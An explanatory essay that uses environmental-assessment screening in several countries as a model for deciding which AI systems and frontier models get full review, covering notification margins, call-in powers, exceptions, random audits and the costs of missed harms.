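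The 75% figure is invented and may be optimistic, because the eight missed projects are the ones that looked harmless by the first gate's measure. If the first gate counted homes and the second official also mostly considers the number of homes, that official will miss most of the same projects. The second review has to use different information, such as a map of wetlands or, for an AI system, a description of who will rely on its output.

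There are some figures on how often European officials find something. Dutch law sets hardly any minimum sizes, so even a small change to a theme park needs an individual check. Fieldfisher Ireland gives these counts from data collected for the European Commission, which are incomplete:

| Country and year | Projects screened | Sent to full assessment | Screened for each one sent |
|---|---|---|---|
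| Netherlands, 2018 | 906 | 3 | 302 |
| Netherlands, 2021 | 896 | 15 | 60 |
| Germany, 2018 | 4,195 | 85 | 49 |
| Germany, 2021 | 4,147 | 146 | 28 |

Low numbers like these could mean that nearly all the projects were harmless or that officials were too lenient. The counts can't show which, because they leave out any dangerous projects the officials missed. But flagging so few projects limits how many dangerous ones officials can catch. If the officials in the example flagged projects at the 2018 Dutch rate, they would flag three of the 940 and catch at most three of the eight dangerous ones.

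Germany uses a simpler check for small projects. A wind farm of 20 or more turbines always needs a full assessment, and one with 6 to 19 gets a general examination. For three to five turbines, officials first check only whether the site is ecologically sensitive. If it isn't, they stop there. A company could screen small AI deployments the same way, first asking whether the system will be used somewhere like a hospital, a benefits office or a power plant, and looking further only if the answer is yes.

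### Notification and call-in

British Columbia, in Canada, looks more closely at only some of the projects that fall below its thresholds for a full review. Its *Reviewable Projects Regulation* (2019) requires developers to notify the province of a new project that would need a full review if the threshold were 15% lower. The threshold for a new mineral mine is 75,000 tonnes of ore a year, so a developer who plans to produce more than 63,750 tonnes must notify the province. The margin is wider for some effects. Clearing 600 hectares of land normally requires a full review, and clearing 450 requires a notification. Emitting 380,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year normally requires a full review, and emitting 125,000 requires a notification.

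Under the *Project Notification Policy* (2024) of British Columbia's Environmental Assessment Office, the office publishes the notification within 14 days, tells the First Nations whose territories overlap the site, and may invite public comments for 21 days. Within 60 days, the head of the office must end the matter, order further review of the notification, or refer the project to the environment minister, who can require a full assessment. The developer can't start work in the meantime. The office also wants to use the notifications when it reconsiders the thresholds, which would give it data on projects that reviewers at most gates never see.

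A margin like this makes the threshold harder to avoid. A mining company can escape a full review by giving up a single tonne, but to escape notification too, it has to give up 15% of its output. The margin also catches some split projects. If Ireland had the same rule for its 500-home threshold, a builder who divided a 900-home estate into two applications for 450 homes each would have to notify the authority of both, but one who divided it into three applications for 300 would not have to notify the authority of any.

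A 15% margin is far too small for training compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 8.5×10²⁵ FLOP in less than two months. The margin would have to be closer to a factor of ten. Developers could notify officials of any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a short summary of its test results, and face a full review above 10²⁶ FLOP or when an official asks for one. This would answer part of David Sacks's objection to the lower threshold, because a notification costs much less than an independent evaluation. It would also produce evidence that neither side in that dispute has about models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

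Notification is only useful if someone can act on it. In England, projects below the threshold normally need no screening, but the Secretary of State, a national minister, can screen one anyway. The local planning authority can't, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. In France, the authority or the developer can ask for an individual check of a project below the threshold. Germany has no such power, so its assessment law doesn't require screening for a wind farm with two turbines, wherever it is, though other conservation laws may apply. Fieldfisher Ireland recommends a call-in power for any system that exempts projects by size.

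Officials seldom call in a project they haven't heard of, so there is good reason to combine the two designs, as British Columbia does. Its minister must also consider whether the project's effects would be at least as large as those of projects above the threshold, which gives developers some idea of when to expect a call-in. American AI developers have much less information to judge by, since the federal government hasn't published its criteria.

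### Exceptions that cancel an exemption

An exception written into the rules doesn't depend on an official noticing the project. England, Germany and Austria set lower thresholds for projects near sensitive sites, and Microsoft's three criteria for sensitive uses work similarly.

Research on a related problem, deciding which AI incidents need an international response, offers some evidence on which exceptions would suit AI. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) borrowed an idea from the World Health Organization, whose member countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Their framework has a short list of events that always trigger escalation, even if nobody has been hurt: an AI system helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model.

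The researchers tried their framework on ten incidents and escalated five. They escalated a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign at once because it matched the framework's list. A wave of sexual deepfakes, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, didn't match the list, and a single image might not have met the framework's separate test for severity. The framework caught the wave only by grouping incidents with the same cause, as EU rules already require financial firms to do with computer failures. The trial was small and the researchers applied their own framework, so it is better evidence of what a list misses than of how well this framework would work in practice.

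Some harms have no single event to report, as when a chatbot makes a small share of its users more distressed every week. For these, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. A gate could use the same rule after release. If a company exempted a chatbot from full review because it expected one serious complaint per 100,000 users, the exemption could end automatically if the rate reached three per 100,000.

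Each exception adds work, so it has to be fairly specific. "Could affect people's wellbeing" would apply to almost every product Microsoft makes.

### Auditing the projects that passed

To learn how many dangerous projects these designs still miss, officials have to pick screened-out projects at random and review them in full. Meta says it audits automated decisions, a rare example of a company claiming to do something like this, but Allyn and Bond report no sample size or error rate.

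The sample has to be larger than most people would expect. Suppose officials audit 60 of the 940 screened-out projects and find nothing wrong. If 5% of the 940 were dangerous, the chance that 60 randomly chosen projects are all safe would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. That is just low enough to rule out a 5% share by the usual standard. Shares much below 5% remain plausible, so up to about 47 of the 940 could still be dangerous. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the highest plausible share after n clean audits at about 3 ÷ n.

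| Projects audited, none dangerous | Highest plausible share of misses | Projects out of 940 | False-negative rate if the gate caught 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 47 | 80% |
| 150 | 2% | 19 | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 9 | 43% |

(The rule slightly overstates the risk when the sample is a large part of the total, as in the last row.)

An audit of 60 projects can therefore find no misses even if the gate misses four in five dangerous projects. In the example, where the gate misses eight, officials who audit 60 projects have a 59% chance of finding none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to audit nearly 300, which would cost about $400 million. That is more than the cost of running the second look and doing its 53 extra reviews for five years.

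Audits make more sense for an organisation with many small projects, because the sample size depends on the share of misses it wants to detect and hardly at all on the number of projects. If Meta audited 300 automated decisions and found no bad ones, it could conclude that probably fewer than 1% of its automated decisions were bad. Those 300 are under 2% of the roughly 19,400 decisions it could automate in a year, but even a 1% rate would mean 194 bad decisions a year. An agency with fewer projects could audit 60 a year and combine five years of results, provided the projects and the gate stay much the same, which is a reasonable assumption for housing estates but a poor one for AI.

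Auditors can also concentrate on the projects most likely to be dangerous, such as those just below the threshold. They will find more misses that way, but they still need to check some of the rest at random to find dangers they didn't expect.

The threat of an audit may also keep applicants honest, if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a developer can avoid a $1.4 million full review by giving a false answer on the form. With 60 audits among 940 projects, the chance of being caught is about 6%. For lying to lose money on average, the penalty would have to be more than about $20 million, on top of the cost of the review.

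### Who makes the decision

At Meta, the product team decides whether to ask for a human review. Zvika Krieger, the company's former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that nobody judges them mainly on privacy. Meta judges them on how quickly they launch products. Krieger added that some self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

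An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a more general case against letting companies assess their own risks. It cites research by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who found that firms lack independence and that this matters most for monitoring. It also cites Kenneth Bamberger, who argues that the routines companies develop to work efficiently can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. Other scholars reply that companies have most of the expertise and resources, so nobody else could realistically assess the risks. The essay acknowledges that reviewers need this expertise but calls for involving outsiders with other kinds of knowledge too.

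The two sides disagree less about screening than about full reviews. A developer may be the only one who can test a model properly, but it doesn't take a machine-learning expert to decide that a system for ranking patients needs a closer look. The developer can supply the facts and someone else can make the decision, as happens under EU environmental law. Microsoft gets part of the same benefit by asking employees for facts and using fixed rules to set the risk level, since it is harder to give a slanted answer to "Will children use this?" than to "Is the risk low?"

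Separating the roles can take little extra time. American federal guidance recommends that the employees who test or audit an AI system be different people from those who develop or deploy it, and Australia's second officer adds only some reading time. But independence from the developer doesn't guarantee a strict decision. Dutch municipalities and regional environmental agencies carried out 779 of the country's 896 screenings in 2021, and a town council may itself want the project under review, such as a new business park.

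### Thresholds and exemptions that expire

Most thresholds stay in force until somebody changes them. Ireland first adopted its current list in 2001, and European court rulings have since strengthened the requirement to consider a project's nature and location as well as its size. California reviews its AI definitions every year, but they change only if the legislature acts.

An exemption with an expiry date ends unless officials renew it, so they have to produce some evidence that it is still safe. The five-year limits in Congress's 2005 exclusions for oil and gas wells worked similarly. Someone still has to check the dates, though, as shown by the pipeline approval that came eight years too late.

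How long an exemption should last depends on how fast the facts behind it change. The case for exempting American open-weight models rests partly on their being six to seven months behind closed models in hacking, so an exemption on that basis should expire within about six months. Meta could use expiry dates too. When a new kind of product doesn't fit its existing requirements, senior experts decide what to do, and Meta turns their decision into a requirement it can apply to later products. That saves the experts from answering the same question twice, but a decision about a chatbot in 2025 may be wrong for an agent that can spend a user's money.

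A legislature could also write a formula into the law that lowers a compute threshold each year in line with algorithmic progress. If efficiency triples every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 3.3×10²⁵ after one year. But officials would have to review more and more models, including many of a kind they had already found harmless. A more manageable rule would lower the threshold on a set date unless officials had tested a sample of models just below it and found them safe.

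Scheduled resets can also make a gate catch less. In April 2015 England raised its screening threshold for housing projects from 0.5 hectares to 5 hectares or 150 homes. This saved councils a lot of screening, but the change in American merger law showed that projects proposed after a threshold rises may be worse than those proposed before.

### How much is a miss worth?

The choice between these designs depends mainly on how many full reviews it is worth doing to prevent one miss. In the example, the second look adds 53 reviews and prevents six misses, or about nine reviews per miss prevented. Reviewing everything would add another 887 reviews to catch the last two dangerous projects, or about 440 reviews for each.

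| Cost of one miss | In dollars, at $1.4 million per review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about 9 reviews | Under $12 million | First gate alone |
| About 9 to 440 reviews | $12 million to $620 million | Add the second look |
| More than about 440 reviews | Over $620 million | Full review of every project |

These figures exclude the small effort of the second look and hold only if a full review always prevents the harm. If it did so only half the time, a miss would have to be twice as harmful to justify each step.

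A company with hundreds of AI uses will have some in all three rows. Suppose an internal review costs $20,000. A tool that suggests meeting times might do $5,000 of damage, so a few factual questions are enough. A tool that sorts job applications might do $1 million of damage, 50 times the cost of a review, which justifies a second look by somebody outside the team. A system that controls machinery near workers could do $20 million of damage and should get a full review every time. With a list of exceptions like Microsoft's, the company can send such systems straight to the specialists, so catching them doesn't depend on a second look. It can also afford random audits of the rest at $20,000 each.

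A company left to itself will probably set the threshold for closer review too high, because it weighs the cost of a review against only its own losses from a miss, while users bear much of the harm. If the company pays for only a tenth of the damage, a miss that costs society as much as 50 reviews costs the company only as much as five, and the closer review no longer seems worth doing. This is one reason to have an outside rule about which uses need closer review, even when the company does the reviewing.

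A regulator of frontier models has far fewer projects to screen and much more to lose from each miss. Only a handful of American companies develop such models. Meta was the last major one holding out when the federal government was asking them to submit to reviews in June 2026, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Suppose developers produce 60 frontier models a year, three of them dangerous, and a proper review costs $10 million. A gate that sent only 15 to review and missed one of the three would save $450 million compared with reviewing all 60. California counts more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident as a catastrophe, so one such incident would cost more than twice what the gate saved.

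On those numbers, the regulator should review every frontier model and use its gate mainly to find out which models exist. A low notification threshold and a call-in power do that cheaply. Staffing may be a harder limit than money, because a government can find $600 million sooner than it can hire enough specialists to run 60 good evaluations. If the regulator has staff for only 40, it should do those 40 properly, starting with the models it could never recall.

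Some companies need both approaches. Meta has about 1,800 products, features and data practices to review each month, and it also trains large models. A questionnaire with an instant answer may be sensible for a new button on Instagram, but Meta trains so few frontier models that it doesn't need to put them through the same process.
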